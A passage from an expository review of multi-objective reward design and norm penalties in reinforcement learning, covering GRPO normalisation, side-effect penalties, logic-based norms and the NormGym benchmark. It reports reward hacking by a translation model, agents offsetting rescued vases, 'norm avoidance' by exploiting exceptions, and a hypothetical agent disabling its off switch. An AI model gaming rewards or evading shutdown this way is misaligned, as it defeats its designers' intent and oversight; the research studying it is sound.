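| A | 10 | 0 | +0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 1 | +1.09 | +2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |

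With ordinary GRPO, training encourages answer A, which is successful but unfair, almost as strongly as answer C, which is successful and fair. If each score is normalised separately, A's unfairness cancels out its success.

One score dominates because the designer added scores with very different spreads. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't cause this, because it divides every answer's result by the same number. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the division leaves the relative weights of the scores unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO without the division in a simple choice task, and it too was slow to learn the less variable scores, or failed to learn them.

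### What separate normalisation achieved

Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into Japanese or Chinese. They scored accuracy and readability separately, and the readability scores varied more. Under GRPO, one model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, learned to get a high readability score for Japanese by answering in simple English. Its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60 under GRPO but rose to 0.66 under MO-GRPO.

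The same model also learned to avoid Chinese when the task was to translate into Chinese. The researchers then tried a more direct fix by adding a large penalty to the readability score for any text that was not in Chinese. The table shows how often the model's output was not in Chinese.

| Training | Original scores | With the language penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 1.2% |
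| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 0.6% |

Normalising the scores prevented most of the damage without anyone having to predict the trick. Once the researchers knew about the trick, correcting the score itself worked even better. In another test, they estimated each score's average and spread in advance and kept those values fixed during training. Neither this method nor MO-GRPO led to reward hacking, so the scores seem to need a sensible scale, but not one recalculated for every group.

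Designers do not always want every score to have equal influence. In a test with one score that tended to favour longer answers and another that rewarded staying close to a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed the models. Ichihara and colleagues think this is the right outcome when both scores matter. They acknowledge that weighting safety and style equally would be a poor choice, and that they used automatic judges instead of people.

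Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a second reason to normalise scores separately. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each can earn 1 point for correctness and 1 for format. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns a single point, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the better answer earns both points, the advantages are the same, so GRPO encourages the model no more for meeting both criteria than for meeting one. Normalising the scores separately gives the better answer an advantage of 0.71 for one point and 1.41 for two. GDPO then rescales the results across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps the updates from growing as the designer adds more scores.

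In tests of whether a model with 1.5 billion parameters could call software tools correctly, training it with GDPO instead of GRPO raised its average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%. The share of answers in the right format rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

Later results for GDPO are more mixed. Hu and colleagues trained a coding model in four sizes. Averaged over four coding tests, GDPO scored within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Their own method, CorrGRPO, scored higher than both at every size. It divides the sum of the scores by a number based on the correlations between them. This changes how strongly training responds to each prompt, but not how the scores trade off between answers to the same prompt.

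*Two is better than one* (2026) supports separate normalisation. In its experiments, adding the scores before normalising them reduced accuracy, and one score influenced the model about ten times as strongly as the other. But in *What Broke & Why* (2026), four attempts at separate normalisation all did worse than a baseline that counted the secondary scores only when the answer was correct. This is weak evidence against the method, because one attempt crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

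### What normalisation does to the weights

Normalising each score separately removes the effect of a penalty's size. If one answer in a group of 16 breaks a rule, dividing the penalty scores by their standard deviation gives the same result whether the penalty is 3 or 300. To make violations count more, a designer has to multiply the normalised penalty scores by a weight.

Even then, the trade-off between the scores changes from prompt to prompt. If one of the 16 answers breaks the rule, the gap between the normalised scores for breaking it and keeping it is about 4.1. If eight break it, the gap is only 2. A violation is therefore penalised about half as much when half the answers contain it as when only one does.

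*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves more generally that two answers with equal weighted totals can receive different advantages when each score is normalised separately. It presents this as a benefit, because training keeps more information about each score. It is also a drawback for a designer who carefully chose the weights as exchange rates between scores. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights the scores implicitly, so conflicting scores can still interfere.

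Changing the weights may also leave the model's priorities unchanged. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one score for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of text). Staying within the limit was much easier than answering correctly. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit, which clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

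Giving credit for length only when the answer was correct worked better. The table shows the results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always counts | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always counts | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

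When length always counted, the model became less accurate than it had been before training. Making the credit conditional removed the incentive to write short wrong answers and made the effect of lowering the weight on length more predictable. A designer could use the same idea for ethical scores, for example by giving credit for courtesy only if a reply contains no insult.

### Giving low scores more influence

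A designer can also reshape each score before adding it. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) draws on the Inada conditions from economics. These describe goods such as bread, where the first loaf matters enormously to a starving person and each further loaf matters less.

Their transformation uses a threshold τ (tau), which separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones, and a factor β (beta) for how heavily to penalise scores below it. With the settings that did best in their tests, a score r becomes

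- β × (r − τ) if r is at or below the threshold
- ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above it

They set τ to 0 and β to 2. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for each. Each answer's scores add up to 1. If the designer transforms only the harmlessness score, the first answer's total becomes 4 − 6 = −2 and the second's becomes 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.91.

The formula subtracts a fixed 2 points for each unit below the threshold, so it is milder than the economic conditions, which require the value of an extra unit to grow without limit as the supply runs out. The dangerous answer would still get the highest reward if its helpfulness score were above 6.91.

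The researchers tested the transformation on Gemma 2B, a small language model, applying it only to the harmlessness score. A larger language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, it preferred the answers from the model trained with the transformation 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% of the time for helpfulness. More than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

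In this experiment, penalising low scores more heavily seems to have mattered more than flattening high ones. When the researchers kept the logarithm but set β to 1, the model began evading questions and won only 7% of decided comparisons on helpfulness. When they kept β at 2 and removed the logarithm, it won 65% on harmlessness and 60% on helpfulness.

However, one variation in the 2025 paper casts doubt on the main finding. The researchers applied the formula to helpfulness instead, with β = 1, no logarithm and a threshold of −3. These settings just add 3 to every helpfulness score, which can't change how any two answers rank. The resulting model still won 75% of decided comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, the same as in the main result. Differences this large can evidently arise without any change in how the scores trade off, so the main result is weak evidence that the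 transformation helps.

The results also varied widely with the settings. When the formula was applied to helpfulness with β = 3 and the logarithm, moving the threshold from −3 to 0 lowered the win rate on helpfulness from 59% to 29%. In the 2026 workshop version of the paper, the researchers acknowledge that the method is sensitive to its settings and that they tested it only on small models.

### Making a finished policy fairer

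All of these methods require the designer to choose the combination before training. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust a finished policy while it is in use. Their method, QFair, leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a second network to estimate how much each action would contribute to fairness. The agent then chooses actions with

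new probability ∝ old probability × exp(λ × fairness estimate)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the original policy takes one action 80% of the time and a fairer action 20% of the time. With fairness estimates of −1 and +1 and λ = 1, the probabilities become about 35% and 65%. With λ = 0, the policy stays as it was.

The fairness measure sorts everyone's total rewards from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the largest weight. Suppose two people have 10 and 2 so far, and the weights are 1 for the lower total and 0.5 for the higher. Giving one more unit to the poorer person gives a score of 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8, while giving it to the richer person gives 2 + 0.5 × 11 = 7.5. If their totals were reversed, it would be better to give the unit to the other person. The network therefore needs the running totals as input as well as the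 current situation, and the system must be able to observe each person's rewards while it is in use.

QFair rescales the estimates at each step so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1 across the available actions. With only two actions, the estimates always become −1 and +1, so a tiny difference in fairness changes the probabilities as much as a large one. Normalising scores in GRPO has the same drawback.

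In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, the adjusted policies kept the two populations closer together and protected the smaller one better than the original policies did. The results were less encouraging in a task with four crops, where fairness meant harvesting all of them. The table shows the results for policies trained with PPO, a common learning algorithm.

| Policy | Total reward | Best crop | Worst crop |
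|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Adjusted with QFair | 804 | 724 | 0.03 |
| Trained for fairness from the start | 483 | 203 | 52 |

QFair raised the total reward, mostly from the two middle crops, but the worst crop still earned almost nothing. Training for fairness from the start raised the worst crop's reward much more, but considerably lowered the total. It was also unreliable, because with two other learning algorithms the worst crop still earned 0.05 or less.

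The question raised by the coin toss also applies to QFair. Siddique and colleagues aim to make the average rewards fair. They reject averaging the fairness of each episode because, they argue, it cannot guarantee fairness. Yet their theorem shows that the rewards used to train the second network add up to the fairness of each episode, so training on them maximises the average fairness per episode, which is the objective they reject.

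These two aims can conflict. We can treat the scores in the three-policy example as the payoffs of two people and use the weights of 1 and 0.5. The coin toss then has average payoffs of (5, 5), which score 7.5, while the balanced policy scores 6. But if each episode is scored separately, the coin toss produces (10, 0) or (0, 10), which both score 5, so the balanced policy scores higher.

### Whether one number can be enough

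David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton defended using a single reward in "Reward is enough" (2021). They proposed that maximising a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence, including language and social intelligence. In their view, a single reward can cover several goals because one number can represent a weighted combination of them.

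Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022). According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that combining several objectives into one number hides important trade-offs and creates safety risks. The two papers partly address different questions, since a single reward might be enough to make a system intelligent without being a safe way to make it ethical.

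In 2021, David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. One example is a fairness rule for an agent that judges two identical applicants one after the other. The agent may be lenient or strict, as long as it treats both alike, so the designer wants two lenient or two strict decisions to score higher than one of each, in either order.

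If the reward for each decision ignores the other decision, both consistent pairs cannot score higher than both mixed pairs. Together, the two consistent pairs contain one lenient and one strict decision for each applicant. The two mixed pairs contain the same decisions, so the two totals must be equal. If the state includes a record of the first decision, the designer can solve this by rewarding a second decision that matches it.

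In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues identified the conditions under which a reward can express a designer's preferences. All but one come from the standard theory of rational choice, and the other concerns how preferences carry over from one moment to the next. One of the standard conditions, independence, rules out a common preference for tossing a coin between two equally good outcomes. A designer might consider (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally good, but prefer the toss because it gives both people an equal chance. The average reward from the toss is halfway between the rewards for the two outcomes, so if those are equal, no reward based on what happens in each episode can rank the toss higher.

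A single reward can therefore express fairness within each episode, as long as the agent keeps track of what everyone has received, but it cannot express a preference for equal chances. These results also do not resolve Vamplew's concern about safety, because a suitable reward may exist and still be very hard to write.

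## Deciding what counts as a violation

The composite reward subtracts a penalty for each violation. Before choosing its size, a designer has to write a predicate, a test that returns yes or no for each step. "Do not harm others" is too vague to be a predicate, because two careful programmers could write tests for it that give different results for the same event.

### From a principle to a test

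A test of acts for a robot that delivers meals in a hospital might flag the robot whenever it drives faster than walking pace within a metre of somebody. A test of outcomes would flag it whenever somebody gets hurt. The first test can be applied immediately, but it penalises fast passes that hurt nobody and misses a robot that parks in front of a fire exit. The second covers every way of injuring people, but the result depends partly on luck, and the injury may come long after the action that caused it.

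The designer also has to decide whether accidents count. A log of positions and moves doesn't record intentions, so programmers use a stand-in, such as whether the agent's own move led to the contact. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) penalises a collision only if the agent chose to move into the occupied square, and never treats being pushed as a violation. Penalising unavoidable accidents can discourage the agent from doing its job. If somebody steps in front of the robot on one trip in 50 and each collision carries a penalty of 20, the average penalty is 0.4 per trip. If a trip otherwise earns a reward of only 0.3, the robot does better by staying in the kitchen.

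The designer must also decide whether a violation that lasts many steps counts once or at every step. Suppose the penalty is 3 per violation and the robot blocks a doorway for 50 steps. If this counts as one violation, the robot loses 3, and after the first step the penalty gives it no reason to move. If every step counts, it loses 150, which is 50 times the penalty for knocking somebody over in a single step.

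Finally, harming someone means leaving them worse off, so a test for harm needs a baseline. Suppose a patient's strength is 6 when the robot arrives and 4 when it leaves, but would have fallen to 3 without the robot. The patient lost 2 compared with the start, but gained 1 compared with what would have happened anyway.

### Compared with what?

Researchers worked through the baseline problem in 2018 and 2019 while studying side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Nobody can list everything that a robot should leave alone, so they tried penalising change in general:

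reward = task reward − β × distance between the current state and a baseline state

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines on small grids.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it fails when the world changes by itself. In one grid, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there just as fast without touching the sushi. But once the person has eaten, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent incurs a penalty. Under two of the three distance measures, agents learned to knock the sushi off the belt. These agents scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour and 0 is taking the sushi, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

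Another baseline is the state that would exist had the agent done nothing from the start. This removes the agent's reason to take the sushi, but creates a new problem in a grid where the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the vase would break at step 3, and the agent loses 2 for each step in which the vase's condition or position differs from the baseline.

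| Step | Baseline: agent does nothing | Agent keeps the vase safe | Agent puts the vase back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on the belt | takes it off: +50 − 2 | takes it off: +50 − 2 |
| 2 | on the belt | off the belt: −2 | on the belt, further back: −2 |
| 3 | broken | off the belt: −2 | still on the belt: −2 |
| 4 to 20 | broken | off the belt: −2 per step | broken: 0 |
| **Return** | 0 | 10 | 44 |

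The agent does best by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then letting the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. Agents learned to do this under most versions of the penalty that used this baseline, although an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

The third baseline compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on just the latest step. The agent then receives a penalty of 2 for taking the vase off the belt and no further penalty for leaving it off, so its return is 48. Putting the vase back would add another penalty of 2 and reduce the return to 46, so the agent keeps the vase safe.

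Even this comparison can miss a delayed effect. When the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks, doing nothing on that step would not have saved it, so the agent gets no penalty for the breakage. Comparing two imagined futures fixes this. One starts with the agent's action and the other with a step of doing nothing, and the agent stays idle from then on in both.

"Doing nothing" isn't always a neutral choice, either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where letting go of the controls at any moment leads to a crash. If outcomes are compared with that crash, the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee over the seats. A designer would have to choose a better default, such as following the road, but it is hard to define one that suits every task.

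### How much has changed

The distance measure matters as well as the baseline. A test of whether the agent could still get back to the baseline state gives the same result for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which instead averages the loss of access over all possible states. Two vases, each whole or broken, have four possible states. Breaking one vase puts two of the four out of reach, for a score of 0.5, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a score of 0.75.

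Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced access to states with the ability to do other tasks. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions that it never pursues. For each one, it estimates the return that the agent could still achieve after an action, Q(action), and after doing nothing, Q(nothing). The penalty is proportional to

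sum over the extra rewards of |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|

The extra rewards can be random. In one test, five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate irreversibly into a corner. Many tasks depend on the same things, so protecting the ability to do a few of them tends to protect the rest.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would allow an agent to disable its own off switch, for example, because doing so increases what the agent can achieve. The drawback is that the formula also penalises useful improvements. Both measures also concern what the agent could do, so an injury to a person counts only to the extent that it changes the agent's own options.

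These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but the idea is still used. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the estimated returns with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's strength during use, to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Writing norms in logic

When designers can state the rules, they don't need a general measure of change. But real rules have definitions and exceptions, which a simple list of forbidden actions leaves out. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, uses a logic designed for rules that hold unless something overrides them. Suppose a car turns right at a red light, where the law forbids proceeding but permits a right turn if it is safe. The check has four steps:

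1. A program lists the facts, such as a red light and a pedestrian half a metre from the car's path.
2. "Counts-as" norms connect these facts to the terms in the law. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe.
3. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from rules, applies the prohibition and checks whether the exception holds.
4. If it can prove that the action is forbidden, the agent receives a fixed penalty. Otherwise the penalty is 0.

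The pedestrian is within a metre, so the exception does not apply and the agent receives a penalty. It would receive no penalty for the same turn if nothing were that close.

Neufeld tested this on a tiny version of the arcade game Pac-Man, in which eating a ghost earns 200 points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Eating a person counted as not being benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person. The table shows results over 1,000 test games. The filter is a separate program that blocks forbidden moves during play.

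| Method | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 0.851 |
| Penalty during training | 82.0% | 0.142 |
| Filter during play | 46.6% | 0 |
| Both | 86.3% | 0.001 |

With the penalty alone, the agent still committed about one violation every seven games, even though the test for violations followed directly from the written norms. The filter alone stopped the violations but hampered the agent, which had never learned to plan around the rule. With both in place, Pac-Man ate only one ghost, by accident, when he collided with it just as he ate the pellet that made it edible. When Neufeld added a norm that explicitly permitted eating blue ghosts, the trained agents behaved exactly like the agent without norms.

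### Conflicting norms and duties after a breach

Two norms can conflict. A driver must obey the speed limit, but a parent taking a dying child to hospital ought to speed. Neufeld's method lets the designer rank the norms, and an agent that follows the higher one is not penalised for breaking the lower one. This seems right for the parent, who did not cause the emergency, but too lenient for someone who promised the same hour to two people, because an agent would then have no reason to avoid creating the conflict.

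Duties that arise only after another duty has been broken are harder to handle. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the classic case, in which someone who ought to go and help their neighbours, but isn't going to, ought not to tell them that help is coming.

For a simpler example, suppose a courier robot must deliver a parcel now and, if it doesn't, must notify the recipient. It can deliver, notify, or carry on with other errands. In Neufeld's method, the duty to deliver forbids both other actions and overrides the duty to notify, so both get the same penalty. If the penalty is 3 and notifying loses 1 more point for the working time it takes, notifying scores −4 and carrying on with errands scores −3, so once the robot has given up on delivering, training favours carrying on without notifying the recipient.

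Counting every broken duty separately would help here, because notifying breaks one duty and silence breaks two. With a penalty of 3 per broken duty, notifying scores −4 and silence −6. But a plain count ignores how serious each breach is, so a robot that parks badly twice has two violations and one that injures somebody and calls for help has only one. Cancelling a violation once the agent has made amends is no better, since the agent could then break the rule and repair the damage without penalty. Neufeld suggests graded penalties, with the largest for breaking a duty and making no amends. The gap between the grades has to exceed the reward the agent loses by making amends.

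### Letting stakeholders argue about exceptions

A designer who writes all the exceptions alone will miss some, and other people may reject the ones the designer includes. In the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) distinguishes failing to comply with a norm from violating it. A norm is activated when its condition holds and defeated when an exception applies. An agent that acts against a defeated norm, like the speeding parent, fails to comply with it but does not violate it.

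To decide whether a norm is defeated, Alcaraz's system simulates a debate between models of the people concerned, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. Suppose a taxi breaks the speed limit. The passenger's model supplies the argument that someone on board is seriously ill. The city's model supplies the counterargument that children are leaving a school on the route. If nothing defeats the second argument, it defeats the first, and speeding is a violation. If a third argument shows that the school is closed today, the second is defeated and the exception applies again. The agent learns to estimate future violations separately from future reward, so a high fare need not cancel out a breach.

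This lets people see why a norm applied, but the result depends on which arguments the models contain. Alcaraz points out that a manufacturer may not want to reveal how its product works, even if that information would settle the debate. Writing the exceptions also takes a lot of work, and the thesis proposes an algorithm for extracting them from records of behaviour.

An AI system can also exploit exceptions to a rule. A taxi that is allowed to speed with a sick passenger on board could learn to seek out sick passengers when it is running late. Alcaraz calls gaming the norms in this way "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking.

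### Learning a rule from its penalties

So far the designer has known the rule. An agent that arrives in a new workplace or community may have to work it out from other people's reactions. NormGym tests this ability. Li and colleagues built a grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a library. A newcomer has to reach two goals in order, such as taking a seat and then leaving, among other agents who mostly follow a hidden norm.

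There are 50 norms, all deliberately arbitrary so that a language model can't rely on customs it already knows:

- Twelve concern access, such as never leaving by the right-hand door.
- Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on odd-numbered turns.
- Sixteen concern coordination, such as queueing in a zigzag.
- Eleven concern allocation, such as which group may sit where.

Each norm has an exact test for whether it has been broken. An agent can make a forbidden move, but a red cross that everyone can see then marks the agent for one step. The agent's reward falls by 20 for a violation, 5 for a collision and 0.1 for each step, and rises by 10 for each goal.

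A penalty shows the newcomer that it broke a rule, but not which one. Much of that information comes from the moves that nobody penalises. Suppose the newcomer leaves by the right-hand door on turn 6 and is penalised. The rule might forbid using that door, moving on even turns, or moving on turns divisible by three. If another agent moved on turn 4 without a penalty, the rule can't be about even turns, and an unpenalised move on turn 9 would rule out multiples of three.

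Each language model spent 200 steps in the café and wrote down what it believed the norm was. The researchers then held this belief fixed and tested the model in new episodes, in the café and in a layout it had not seen. Taking the shortest route to the goals always broke the norm. Joint success means reaching both goals without ever breaking the norm.

| Newcomer | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layout |
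|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human for each norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller open models reached at most 4% joint success. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and use the best performance on each, so they show that people can solve the task but don't measure how well an average person does. GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success more than doubled when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the rule rather than following it.

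The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after seeing others penalised, and hardly at all after seeing others behave acceptably. From step 40 to step 96, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves in that time without a penalty, but the model revised its belief only when it was penalised itself. The models also invented rules, and 43% of the individual rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs had no basis in the true norm. NormGym's sanctions are immediate, public and always correct. Members of real communities miss violations and raise false alarms, so their norms would be harder to learn.

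Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm, but the training helped only a little. On norms it had not trained on, the model's joint success rate rose from 0% to 13.7%, and its beliefs still barely changed when it watched other agents.

### When a penalty teaches an agent to stand still

The researchers also trained small agents from scratch, a separate one for each norm, with a million steps of practice in the café. These agents were deep Q-networks, or Q-learners built on a neural network. One version used a plain network and the other a convolutional network, which suits maps and images. They trained both versions with and without the penalties.

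| Network and layout | Task success: without / with penalties | Joint success: without / with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, café | 100.0% / 10.7% | 6.7% / 8.0% |
| Convolutional, café | 98.3% / 16.0% | 8.7% / 12.7% |
| Plain, new layouts | 23.7% / 3.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% |
| Convolutional, new layouts | 34.3% / 11.3% | 4.0% / 2.0% |

In the café, the penalties nearly eliminated task success and raised joint success by 1.3 to 4 percentage points. With penalties, both versions waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing else. Waiting would have scored well on a measure of violations alone, so joint success also requires the agent to finish the task.

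The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the norm penalty, because the agents without that penalty had no collision penalty either. A collision penalty alone may make agents wait in a crowded café. Each agent had only one training run per norm.

The reward ranks the outcomes sensibly. Suppose a route takes 30 steps. Without discounting, finishing it with no violations earns 20 − 3 = 17, finishing with one violation earns −3, waiting for 100 steps earns −10, and finishing with two violations earns −23. An agent that hasn't discovered that it may move only on odd turns would commit about 15 violations along the route, so waiting is much better until it finds the rule, but waiting gives it little chance to do so. With penalties, neither version achieved joint success on the procedure or coordination norms. Almost all of their successes came from access norms, where a violation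 depends only on the square that the agent enters.

Li and colleagues then added a hint that gave agents 6 points for each move towards the current goal and deducted 6 for each move away. Task success in the café rose to 39.0% for the plain network and 54.7% for the convolutional one. Joint success rose from 8.0% to 8.7% for the plain network but fell from 12.7% to 7.3% for the convolutional one. The hint got the agents moving again, but it didn't indicate which moves the norm allowed.

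## How large the penalty should be

A penalty works only if it outweighs what the agent gains by breaking the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. An agent that considers only the current round will therefore cooperate if the penalty for each defection is more than 1 point. A penalty of 0.9 is too small and 1.1 is enough. Raising it from 1.1 to 100 doesn't change the best policy.

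This calculation assumes that the violation detector catches every defection and never flags anything else.

### Missed defections and false alarms

Suppose the detector flags a defection with probability p and a cooperative move with probability q. If the penalty is d, an agent loses p × d on average by defecting and q × d by cooperating. Cooperation is the better choice only if the difference between these losses is greater than the 1 point gained by defecting:

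(p − q) × d > 1, or d > 1 / (p − q)

The last column of the table gives the average payoff from cooperating with a cooperator when the penalty is exactly at the threshold.

| Detector | p | q | Threshold | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Poor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |

If p equals q, the flags carry no information and no penalty works.

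Suppose the agent may also sit out the round for a payoff of 2. With the poor detector, the penalty has to be above 10, so cooperating yields less than 2 and the agent sits out. Cooperation beats sitting out only if 3 − q × d is above 2, which means d must be below 1/q. The penalty therefore has to lie between 1/(p − q) and 1/q, which is possible only if p is more than twice q. With the fair detector, any penalty between 2 and 10 works. With the poor one, no penalty will produce cooperation, so the designer has to improve the detector. Agents can also stop taking part for reasons other than false alarms. Many agents in NormGym learned to wait even though its detector made no mistakes.

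A very large penalty can't fully replace frequent detection either. A penalty of 2,000 applied to one defection in 1,000 averages 2 per defection, which is above the threshold if there are no false alarms. But an agent that tries defecting 100 times has a 90% chance of never receiving the penalty, so it may well settle on defection before it learns the risk.

### Penalties that arrive late

Discounting weakens a penalty that arrives after the violation. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 10 that arrives 200 steps later counts as 0.99²⁰⁰ × 10, or about 1.3. That is enough with a perfect detector but not with the fair detector, where the penalty must count as at least 2, so the designer would have to raise it to about 15.

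If the delay is known, a larger penalty makes up for the discounting without making cooperation less attractive, because penalties for false alarms also arrive late and are discounted by the same factor. Learning is still harder, because the agent may have made 200 other moves by the time the penalty arrives, which makes it harder to tell which move caused it.

### Computing the smallest sufficient weight

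In a larger environment, nobody can read the gain from a violation off a payoff table. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, published an algorithm in 2021 that calculates how much weight the ethical terms need. The designer supplies three rewards: one for the task, a negative one for breaking norms and a positive one for praiseworthy acts. The agent then trains on

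task reward + w × (norm penalties + praise)

and the algorithm looks for the smallest w above which every best policy is ethical. A policy counts as ethical if no other policy has a better average total for norm penalties or for praise. The search has three steps:

1. Find all the policies that are best for some positive value of w. These lie on the edge of the convex hull described earlier.
2. Pick out the ethical ones.
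3. Find the value of w above which they beat all the others.

The example is a small grid on which garbage blocks an agent's way to its goal. The agent earns 20 at the goal and loses 1 at every other step. It also loses 10 for throwing the garbage at another agent and gains 10 for pushing it into a bin. The table shows the three policies that can be best, with their discounted totals before weighting.

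| What the agent does | Task | Norm penalties | Praise | Best if w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Spares the other agent, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

At w = 0.7 the second and third policies tie, since 0.59 + 0.7 × 2.4 = 2.27. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.71, just above the tie, and report that an agent trained in an environment designed this way learned to use the bin.

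The threshold depends on details unrelated to ethics. The totals in the table fit a discount factor of 0.7, with the civil route two steps longer than the uncivil one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same arithmetic for these three policies would give a threshold of only 0.3, because reaching the goal later would matter less.

The required weight also depends on the states from which the agent must act ethically. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applied the algorithm to a simulation with separate rewards for following instructions, pushing and rescuing. The required weight was 0.53 if the agent had to act ethically only from the usual starting state, and 3.56 if it had to do so from every possible state. If a designer calculates the weight from the starting state alone, the agent may therefore act unethically when it reaches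 a state the designer didn't expect.

### What the embedding guarantees

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists whenever there is at least one ethical policy. The theorem doesn't apply if the only way to reach the bin is to push past the other agent and pushing breaks a norm, because then no policy is best on both penalties and praise.

The definition of an ethical policy can also be too strict when accidents happen by chance. Suppose every trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of an unavoidable collision with a penalty of 10, and there is no praise to earn. Staying at home is then the only policy with the best possible norm score, however useful the trips are. If a trip is worth 5 task points more than staying at home, the algorithm will return a weight of 500,000, which makes staying at home the best policy. Few designers would want this result, even though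 the calculation is correct.

There is little experimental evidence. Vishwanath and colleagues' review of the field up to January 2024 lists four papers that use the garbage game, all from the same team. Vishwanath and colleagues also found that researchers seldom test their methods in shared environments, and generally compare them with agents that have no ethical component. The garbage game team has extended the theory to groups of learners in Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*.

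### Ranking norms instead of pricing them

A designer with several norms often knows which matter more but not how many points each is worth. Ordered normative restraining bolts turn such a ranking into penalties. In *Star Wars*, a restraining bolt is a device that keeps droids obedient. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, used the name for a set of rules attached to a learning agent, which earned extra reward for satisfying them. The rules were written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.

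In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan penalised violations rather than rewarding compliance, because an agent that earns points for compliance may drag out its task to collect more. But designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error. In their ordered version, presented in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* at IJCAI 2025, the designer only ranks the norms.

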